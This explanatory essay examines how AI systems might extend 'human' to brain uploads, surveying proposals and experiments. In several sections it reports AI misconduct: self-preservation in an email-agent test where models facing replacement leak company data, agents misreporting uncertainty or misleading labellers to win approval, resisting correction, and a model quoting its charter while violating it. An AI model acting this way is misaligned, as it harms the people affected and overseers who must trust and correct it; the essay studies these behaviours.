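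The proof assumes that situations arrive at random from a fixed source, that results worsen gradually as situations become stranger, and that the agent sees how well it did whenever it acts. The last assumption clearly fails for uploads, because an AI that switches one off gets no feedback on how bad that was.

### Ask someone

Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear counter and now finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. He wants agents to recognise such situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

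A system can't rely on trial and error for choices it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of an upload. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to 0 on every later step, and the agent can't switch after choosing. An agent that learns only by trying things can't find out which action is better until it has already chosen.

Plaut and his colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can avoid the trap. Both the number of questions the agent asks and its regret, which is the gap between the mentor's expected reward and its own, grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

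The result assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. For uploads, the right measure of similarity is disputed, since an upload is close to its original in memory but far from it in body. Regret is also measured against what the mentor would do, so if the mentor wrongly believes that uploads don't matter, an agent that treats them the same way has zero regret.

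Practical tests have had modest success. In CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run past the coin, Plaut's team let an agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Asking for help whenever the agent had no strongly preferred action worked fairly well. Two kinds of novelty detector that were more sophisticated, one of them an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods was to ask at random moments during play, which worked because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so eventually asks. Asking late is safe in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm, whereas an AI with the wrong rule about uploads might delete several before it asked.

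The person also has to understand the question. A program that is unsure about a picture can show the picture, but a powerful AI may be unsure about a plan that it represents as billions of numbers and that involves technology nobody has seen. Byrnes describes a deliberately silly version in which the detector shuts the AI down and prints out its internal activity. The programmers then work out what it was thinking about and assign the plan a value by hand. He doubts they would have the staff, speed or tools to keep up.

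People can explain strange things to each other because they fit their words to what the listener already knows. An AI could do this too, but its choice of words would influence the supervisor's answer. A supervisor who first hears about uploads through the widow's story may answer differently from one who first hears about the ten thousand cheap workers. Armstrong, on AXRP, calls asking people a practical stopgap for current systems and doesn't expect it to work in the end.

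### Treat the goal as evidence

An AI might also have no reason to ask. If it treats "protect humans" as a complete instruction and already has a rule for what counts as "human", asking can only hinder it in carrying out that instruction. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would avoid asking and would misreport its uncertainty. He proposes designing the agent from the start to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to find out more.

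Inverse reward design is one way for an AI to keep several extensions open. The AI treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they want, and interprets it in light of the situations they had in mind. Designers who were thinking only of ordinary people would have written "protect humans" whether they cared about bodies or minds, so the AI should not be confident of either reading once uploads exist.

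The incentive to ask can be weak, however. Take the building that contains 40 living people and a computer that runs 1,000 uploads, and suppose there is power for only one group. The AI gives each reading a probability of one half. Saving the people scores 40 on both readings. Saving the uploads scores 1,000 on one and 0 on the other, an average of 500. If the AI asks first and then does what the answer recommends, it can expect

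½ × 1,000 + ½ × 40 = 520.

Asking is worth 20 points to an AI that is unsure which reading is right, but nothing to one that is certain of either. If the delay would lose more than 20 points, the unsure AI will power the uploads without asking and let 40 people die, based on a reading it considers only 50% likely. This can happen because large numbers on one reading can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

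### Satisfy every candidate to some extent

Armstrong proposes a remedy for that problem. On AXRP, he points out that people can usually combine their values because they care less about each further gain. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers people might give lead to a world with both art and people. He suggests that an AI could treat candidate extensions similarly, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores.

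Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and gives b units to biological people and the remaining u units to uploads. One unit supports one biological person or 1,000 uploads. Under one candidate extension of "human", only biological people count, and the score is b. Under the other, uploads also count, and the score is b + 1,000u.

The plain sum of the two scores is

b + (b + 1,000u) = 100,000 − 998b.

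This is highest when b = 0, so the people get nothing. With logarithms, the AI maximises

ln b + ln(100,000 − 999b).

At the maximum, 1/b = 999/(100,000 − 999b), which gives b ≈ 50.05. The people get about half the resources, and each candidate's score is about half the highest it could be.

The difference is even clearer when the AI thinks that uploads probably don't count and weights the two candidates by their probabilities.

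| Probability that uploads count | Weighted plain sum | Weighted sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 people, 100,000 uploads | 50 people, 49,950 uploads |
| 10% | 0 people, 100,000 uploads | 90 people, 9,910 uploads |
| 1% | 0 people, 100,000 uploads | 99 people, 901 uploads |

With the plain sum, uploads get everything if their probability of counting is above 0.1 per cent. With logarithms, resources are divided roughly in proportion to the probabilities, and this would hardly change if each upload needed fewer resources. If one unit supported a million uploads, the people would still get about 50 units in the first row.

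Byrnes recommends something similar for combining an AI's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. He wants strongly diminishing returns on each score, and perhaps minimum thresholds, so that an extremely high score on one quality can't make up for disastrous scores on all the others.

The method has two weaknesses even in this simple case. First, the division depends on who draws up the list of candidate rules. If the candidates are the three one-feature rules from the earlier example (body, parents and mind), weighted equally, only one counts uploads as human, so people get about 67 units. With the list of twelve rules, six do, so people get about 50. A slightly different standard of simplicity would change the outcome for about 17 people.

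The second weakness appears when resources are scarce. If 100 living people already depend on those 100 units, the AI's compromise takes support away from half of them. Armstrong says that a vast range of trade-offs between values would produce very good worlds. That is plausible if there is plenty for everyone, but it doesn't help patients on a ward that loses its electricity.

### Candidates with opposite signs

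The two candidates in that example both give people a positive value. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Armstrong what happens when candidates disagree about whether something is good or bad. Filan's example is his wish for a high bank balance. It could be extended to mean that he always wants the balance high, or that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both fit everything he has wanted so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, every gain for one candidate is a loss for the other, so no trade can benefit both.

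Armstrong agreed that the method can't handle strictly opposed values, and called it a placeholder to build on. A goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, because a rich enough world can have more of both, but a goal that treats extreme suffering as good is hard to combine with it.

Armstrong argued that strict opposition should nevertheless be rare. If Filan really wanted his balance to fall after some date, he would say or do things that reflected this, such as planning to cash out. Without such evidence, an AI can ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore "grue". Armstrong also suggested that arbitrary candidates would largely cancel out, because for each one in which a value suddenly reverses there is another in which it suddenly doubles. Filan objected that a value and its exact opposite average to zero, which would leave the AI caring about nothing.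 Armstrong replied that reversals deserve less weight, because human values hardly ever reverse suddenly and most people would reject such a change if asked.

This is a good answer about the blockchain, though it works because of what people are like, not because of the averaging. It is less convincing about uploads, where the opposing view is real and there is plenty of evidence of it. Suppose Alice has a year to live and could have her brain scanned today. The scan gives her many more years if the upload would be Alice, but kills her a year early if it wouldn't. Philosophers hold both views, and neither is a contrived reversal like "grue".

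Logarithms don't help here because negative scores have no real logarithm. The AI could measure each candidate's score upwards from its worst outcome, but the answer would then depend on where it placed zero. Suppose uploads receive u of the 100 units, and one candidate scores this u while the other scores it 100 − u. The sum of logarithms is highest at u = 50. If the second candidate's score is 200 − u instead, its ranking of the options stays the same, but the sum is highest at u = 100 and the uploads get all the units.

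### Keep the cases from arising

An AI could avoid these choices by never creating uploads. This would give people more time to decide, and they could still make uploads later. But Alice can't wait, and if the upload would have been her, she dies because of the AI's caution.

The wider harm depends on whether the AI aims to minimize the number of edge cases in the world or only to avoid creating them itself. The first goal would give it a reason to sabotage laboratories that study brain emulation and to stop Ruth's family from getting implants. The second would leave other people free to create edge cases.

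Byrnes favours the second kind of goal for early systems. He wants an AI to regard bad events it caused as much worse than those it had no part in, and expects such an AI to do nothing when in doubt. He thinks people's sense of responsibility is fairly hard to escape on a technicality. A man who builds a robot that robs a bank can't convince anyone, including himself, that the robot is to blame instead of him. An AI with a similar sense could not get round the rule by designing an upload machine and leaving a person to press the button.

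Even this rule can't cover preferences that the AI shapes. An assistant that talks to people every day will influence what they want, and the only way to avoid that altogether would be to stop talking to them.

### "Ask when unsure" has edge cases too

To get around the difficulty of communication, designers could build an AI that aims to clear up doubtful cases, as a good human assistant does. It could learn which questions are worth raising and how its supervisors prefer to be asked. But "ask when unsure" would then be part of the AI's goal, and it is a learned concept like any other. The AI would have to decide whether it counts as asking if the supervisor is drunk or confused, or if the question is a leading one. If the supervisor has died and left an upload, the AI could not decide whether to ask the upload without already having a view about uploads.

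Byrnes points out that designers wanted a way of handling edge cases partly to protect against bad goals. A separate detector could provide that protection because it can stop the AI whatever its goals are, whereas a desire to ask questions can't, because it is one of the goals that may have gone wrong. Armstrong made the related point on AXRP that the idea of an AI that lets people correct it extends the idea of a well-intentioned assistant, and every example of such an assistant has been human. He added that human feedback is reliable exactly when it reflects what people really value, which the AI doesn't yet know.

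Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that the regress need not prevent a good outcome. An AI that is roughly helpful will want to be more helpful. It will notice that people would like some of its preferences to be different, and will change them accordingly. Its designers don't have to get helpfulness exactly right, because any starting point within what he called "a broad basin of attraction" leads to an acceptable result.

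Byrnes objected in 2020 that an AI would not correct certain errors about what it means for people to want something, how people communicate, and how closely it should monitor itself. Suppose an AI believes that people want whatever they approve of after a conversation with it. It checks its behaviour by talking to them, they approve, and it finds nothing to correct. An AI that has become less inclined to monitor itself is also less likely to notice the change. In 2026 he added that an AI seeking people's immediate approval will flatter them, while one seeking their eventual approval may brainwash them.

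Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI is more pessimistic, for a different reason. He expects powerful AIs to care about particular outcomes, and thinks such an AI would resist any correction that made those outcomes less likely. Byrnes doesn't accept this argument, because an AI could care about both outcomes and being helpful along the way. Byrnes is unsure who is right about helpful preferences, but leans towards pessimism.

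Christiano's argument seems strongest for mistakes that people complain about. If an assistant gives advice that is too long, users will soon tell it so. The argument is much weaker for the concept "human", because that concept determines whose complaints the AI treats as feedback. An AI that has wrongly excluded uploads may treat their protests as merely the output of a program.

### Correcting an AI too much or too little

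Designers could keep correcting the AI from outside instead of relying on it to correct itself. In 2025 Byrnes analysed what happens when they do this too much or too little. In the brain-like systems he studies, one learning process builds the world model, and another keeps adjusting the AI's desires to fit the reward signal more closely.

Too much correction gives the AI desires that reflect the reward signal's faults as well as what it gets right. If the reward includes people's approval, the AI could kidnap their families to make them approve. If it is rewarded whenever labellers agree with its verdicts on new cases of "human", it may come to want their agreement, and misleading them may be the easiest way to get it.

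If the designers stop correcting the AI too early, they are left with its current concept, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random seed. Byrnes considers this a smaller problem than the concept's associations continuing to change as the AI learns. He imagines an AI that aims to be corrigible, meaning helpful and open to correction, and that considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The plan fits some of the AI's associations with being corrigible and conflicts with others. A person would think it over and consult their own sympathies, but the AI might form a preference almost at random, come to dislike every option, or replace the confused concept with new ones that it doesn't care about at all.

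There may be no good moment to stop all correction at once. It would have to come after an AI learned "don't mislead people" but before it learned "don't get caught misleading people". Byrnes expects an AI to learn these in the reverse order, because getting caught has visible effects, such as annoyance, that are easy to learn from. He is more interested in stopping only some corrections, as he thinks the human brain does. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. It adjusts this ability only when someone is physically present, but goes on using it the rest of the time. This could help explain how people can care about the suffering of faceless aliens they will never meet.

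If Byrnes is right, people can extend a concept learned from ordinary cases to very strange ones, but they don't do so reliably. A reader of his analysis pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them. In July 2026 Byrnes added that he had overstated the connection, and that stopping corrections is not the main source of kindness. What the reward responds to matters more, and in this example that is the woman's belief that the aliens are suffering.

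He also warns that designers will tend to underestimate the problem. "Human flourishing" is partly another way of saying "good". When a designer asks herself whether some strange future would count as flourishing, she draws on all her moral feelings, so her answer is almost bound to seem right to her. An AI with a frozen concept has no such feelings, and it may make mistakes that she would find absurd. She therefore can't reliably predict what the AI will do by imagining how she would extend the concept herself.

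## Do language models already extend "human" as people would?

Byrnes's warning about frozen concepts concerns a system that learned "human flourishing" from labelled videos. A language model has much more to learn from. A company first trains it to predict enormous amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it to act as a helpful assistant. The writing includes philosophy papers on personal identity, novels about people who live inside computers, and long online arguments about what rights such people would have. The model has therefore learned from many descriptions of uploads, even though no upload exists.

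### Concepts first, goals later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the optimistic case in a 2025 essay, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives. Carlsmith replies that a model has to understand human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, before anyone shapes its goals, so training is more likely to build its goals out of those concepts. Our ancestors, by contrast, could not have evolved to care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently.

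Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training has produced assistants whose good behaviour mostly carries over to new situations. He complains that pessimists learn from every failure but not from the many successes. The complaint is fair, but people could recognise these successes because they already knew what good behaviour looked like. With uploads, they would first have to agree on the right answer.

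Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests one way a model's goals might come to use concepts from pretraining. Training may favour values that are common in the pretraining text, because the model then has to learn only a pointer to a clear and detailed concept it already has.

"Human", however, can refer to several concepts. Biology textbooks use the word for a species, and writing about human rights uses it for those who deserve protection. A model that has learned from both, and from the arguments of animalists and their critics, can probably list most of the candidate extensions on request. That is useful because listing them was a hard problem for the methods that train predictors to disagree. But even if a model can describe every view of uploads, we don't yet know which view its goals follow. Carlsmith accepts the general point that a system can know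 what a concept means without being motivated by it.

His hopes for safety do not depend on a perfect match with human concepts. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses, even though doctored pictures can lead them to make mistakes no person would make. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, rather than AIs that remake the future according to their own values. The kind of AI he wants would leave people free to decide about uploads even if its own concept of "human" were strange.

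The concept would still matter in two ways. An instruction such as "keep everyone in the building alive" depends on who "everyone" includes. And an AI that pursues a goal under a prohibition may look for plans that fall just outside it, a worry that Carlsmith takes seriously. If the AI may not kill humans, and its concept of "human" covers only living bodies, the prohibition would not stop it from deleting uploads.

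### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Companies shape a model's behaviour after pretraining partly by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Experiments show how models extend what they learn from fine-tuning to new cases, sometimes in surprising ways.

Betley and colleagues trained models to use the bird names of the nineteenth-century painter John James Audubon, some of which are no longer in use. According to a follow-up, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 then took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. Two rules fit the training examples equally well, "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would", and GPT-4.1 learned something like the second. The same examples had a much weaker effect on a model with publicly available weights and no significant effect on the small model Qwen3-8B.

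The best-known case of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers about unrelated matters. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this as the models learning a character. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers from a single subject area, written in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinatory character, and then asked them about other subjects, such as health, careers and car maintenance. The sycophantic models agreed too readily, and the hallucinatory ones confidently made things up. The evil character also carried over, but more weakly.

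How far a lesson spreads also depends on what the model learned before it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task without any standing instructions, then on a second task under a particular instruction. The first stage made the second lesson spread more widely beyond that instruction. This is a little like Edwin and the aeroplane, in that the order of the lessons mattered.

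These experiments suggest a risk in using a few examples to teach a model what counts as "human", though none of them tested that concept. Suppose a company trains a model to deny that any program is a person. The model might learn only that, or it might learn to act like someone who dismisses claims of suffering, which could affect how it treats patients who can't prove they are in pain.

### Explaining the examples first

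A company can also try to influence how a model generalizes a lesson by explaining the reasons for it. Several companies publish a *model spec* or *constitution*, a document that describes how their models should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns from many synthetic documents that discuss such a spec.

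Li and colleagues show the effect with preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

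In Bayesian terms, the cheese examples support both interpretations equally, but the documents raise the prior probability of one. A company could do the same for "protect humans" by explaining that humans deserve protection because they have minds, or because they belong to our species. After training on the same ordinary examples, a model given the first explanation might protect uploads and a model given the second might ignore them.

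Li and colleagues also tested the method on models acting as a company's email agent. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Combining explanatory documents with fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

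Another of their experiments, which bears on how to write a constitution, compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added many detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations did more than subrules to stop models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. In one model, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. Explanations can also help with edge cases of "human" that the subrules miss, such as uploads if the writer didn't think of them. A reason such as "because they can suffer" bears even on beings that the writer never imagined, though it doesn't settle which of them can suffer.

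### What the explanations did not fix

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the approach in an invented world where an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The AI could follow a charter of fairness rules with no mention of cost, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents in favour of one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version of the fine-tuning data, both motives led to the same crew in every example. In the other version, 2 per cent of the examples favoured the motive that the documents had not taught. They then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflict.

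| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The drop makes sense because, after the change, "choose the cheapest crew" fits every example given to the charter model, while the charter fits only 98 per cent of them. The smiling actors in Armstrong's video example gave the unintended reading the same advantage. Similarly, a company that taught its model to value minds could undo this with a few careless examples about software.

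In conversation, the two charter models, with and without contrary examples, also showed similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, although one followed it 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent. In a related experiment, a model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. These results are the most direct support here for the reply to the optimistic case, because the models could state a value correctly and still act on another.

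Some rules of the charter appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples, much as a constitution might mention uploads even if no example involves one. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them. A company could write fictional demonstrations about uploads, but not about cases nobody has foreseen.

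Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. The documents might have made a model more pro-American whether or not it saw any cheese examples. To separate this from the effect that Li and colleagues had in mind, they calculated

T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

where T measures how strongly the model shows the trait. A positive result means that documents and cheese together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. Llama, for example, had a clear effect for American values (0.16) but none for affordability. In the email-agent test, the documents did reduce harm, but contrary examples still did damage. When 2 per cent of the examples opposed the spec, the harmful rate in one model rose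 from 6 to 31 per cent with the documents, compared with 65 per cent without them.

These tests are limited. Most used a single training run for each condition, the crew-assignment world is much simpler than real use, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. Results from two companies' models also differ. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, had more success with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where fine-tuning on conversations gave the model traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. Explanations can clearly influence how a model extends a lesson, but designers can't yet rely on them to determine what "human" covers.

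### Choosing between humans and AIs

A more direct approach is to ask models whose interests they would put first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to reply only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, and then fitted a score to each outcome. In their model, the score of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

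P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose saving a living person has an average score of 1, saving an upload has 0.5, and each variance is 0.25. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the person about 76 per cent of the time.

The scores fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with the model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent values, some of which the researchers find shocking. In some cases, a model valued AIs, including itself, above humans.

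If that is right, it counts against the idea that models adopt people's concern for humans along with their concepts. But a fitted score can look more orderly than the choices behind it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices between moral values could come from a stable ranking. Most sets of choices supported only weak or unstable rankings, and combining a model's responses produced an order that matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three wordings of the same questions shows how this can happen.

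| Wording | Person or upload? | Upload or dog? | Person or dog? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Person | Upload | Dog | None, because the choices form a circle |
| Second | Person | Dog | Person | Person, dog, upload |
| Third | Upload | Upload | Person | Upload, person, dog |
| Majority | Person | Upload | Person | Person, upload, dog |

The majority order is consistent, but the model never produced it under any wording. The forced choice also hides ambiguity, because a model that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot indicate that the case is unclear.

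Models seem to differ from people most where people find a case difficult. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models' and people's decisions about which patient should receive a donated kidney. When one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose a patient most people had not. The models gave more weight than people did to results, such as the years of life gained, and less to things like time on the waiting list. A model could therefore match people on every ordinary case of "human" and still differ from them on uploads.

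Apparently no one has published a systematic test of what models say about uploads. A good one would describe the same upload in several ways, for instance as the widow's husband and as one of the ten thousand cheap workers, and let the model answer that the case is unsettled. It would also have to examine what the model does when its instructions affect an upload, because the charter models' statements were a poor guide to their choices. Even then, agreement with "people" would be hard to score, because philosophers disagree about uploads and most other people have never had to decide.

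### Building the skill in deliberately

Armstrong thinks that none of this will be enough. In August 2026 he argued that AIs need a specific skill, value generalisation, and that developers should build it in rather than wait for it to appear. He distinguishes three ways in which a system can extend its concepts:

- In *naive* generalisation, the system simply applies its existing categories to new cases. A classifier that saw wolves only on snow will call a husky on snow a wolf.
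- In *guided* generalisation, people keep correcting the system, so the judgement comes from them.
- In *explicit* generalisation, the system can extend its concepts robustly by itself, roughly as people do. Human oversight still helps, but the system doesn't depend on it.

Training on human ratings is guided generalisation. Training on explanatory documents arguably is too, since people decide what the documents explain. Armstrong accepts that enough correct examples might eventually teach a model to generalise well, but he sees no reason to be confident of this, or to expect it to happen before the model learns to deceive its trainers. He also wants this skill built into the AI's goals from the start, because a model that can work out what people would value may still pursue something else.

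He breaks the skill into three steps, drawing partly on the psychologist Gary Klein's work on how people make sense of unfamiliar situations. The AI should first notice that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, then pick out the features that bear on the decision, and finally weigh them and reach a verdict. During the last step, it should keep checking whether its description still fits.

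Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing features, because they can compare moral theories and point out the drawbacks of each. He therefore accepts much of the optimistic case, but he has doubts about the earlier steps, because a model that weighs the wrong features will make a good argument for the wrong verdict.

### A chicken described as a fellow

To illustrate this, Armstrong adapted an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. He told Claude Fable 5 about a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong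 asked Claude which listener was correct.

Claude chose the second listener, explaining that small, pale or slow people are still human and that any definition that excluded them would be wrong. It recognised the story of Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the fellow might be one.

Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, though people also say "fellow animal". He says he meant it to be, because future AIs will face misleading descriptions, some accidental and some deliberate. The same could happen with uploads. A company that wanted an AI to delete its uploads could accurately describe them as files that take up space, and the AI would have to work out what else was true of them.

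Still, a single exchange with one model is weak evidence. Armstrong reports no comparison with people, and many readers would probably have pictured a man too. Claude's answer was also defensible, because given only those words, wrongly excluding a real person would have been a much worse mistake than wrongly including a chicken. A proper test would use many disguised cases, include some in which the small pale fellow really is a man, and record how often people and models ask for more information.

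A commenter objected that the test shows a lack of information rather than a lack of skill. Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, which gave them many thousands of bits of evidence, whereas a phrase like "a featherless biped" gives a language model roughly 83 bits. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes accurately could help a model solve this puzzle, but he expected the combined system to fail somewhere else, though he could not predict where. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which still need human oversight. In his view, engineers keep fixing individual failures without fixing their cause. But he conceded that people who expect steady progress to solve the problem can also cite this evidence in their favor.

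Another commenter thought language models generalise worse than people, but by less than critics suppose. The commenter who had counted the bits of evidence also asked how anyone could verify that the AI's moral goals had been met. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. His answer depends on a theory he still hopes to find. It also leaves unclear what counts as extending values well, because people extend "human" in different ways. When a reader asked what the research would involve, he said it was more than training on records of people reasoning about new moral problems, but declined to share all the details. He reports promising early results, but outsiders can't yet judge them.

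### A skill that also makes AIs more capable

Armstrong admits that research on value generalisation is dangerous. To extend "smiling" into a concept of real happiness, for example, an AI has to learn how smiles relate to feelings, hormones, brain activity and what people report, and how each of these can change without the others. An AI that can do this for a human value can do the same for any intermediate goal, such as gaining money or influence. So he expects this research to make AIs more capable in general, and he has found no way to avoid this.

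He would rather take this risk early, while AIs are weaker and easier to modify. He believes companies may build very powerful AIs without explicit generalisation but can't align them without it, so someone will have to develop it eventually.

The strength of this argument depends on his tentative view that current language models lack strong generalisation and probably won't develop it. If he is right, his programme could give AIs an ability they would otherwise lack, which would make it as risky as it could be. As he says, the programme adds less danger and becomes more urgent if the models are developing the ability anyway. But the case for a separate effort to create the ability is then weaker, and researchers might do better to study how the models extend concepts such as "human" and to connect that ability to the models' goals.

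Armstrong leans towards doing the work in a company, which could keep dangerous results secret and sell AIs that people can trust with more responsibility. An independent ethics board would own the company's inventions and could block their use. But secrecy would make it harder for other researchers to check whether the method works. Armstrong concedes that the board would have no real power if the staff could leave and continue the research elsewhere.
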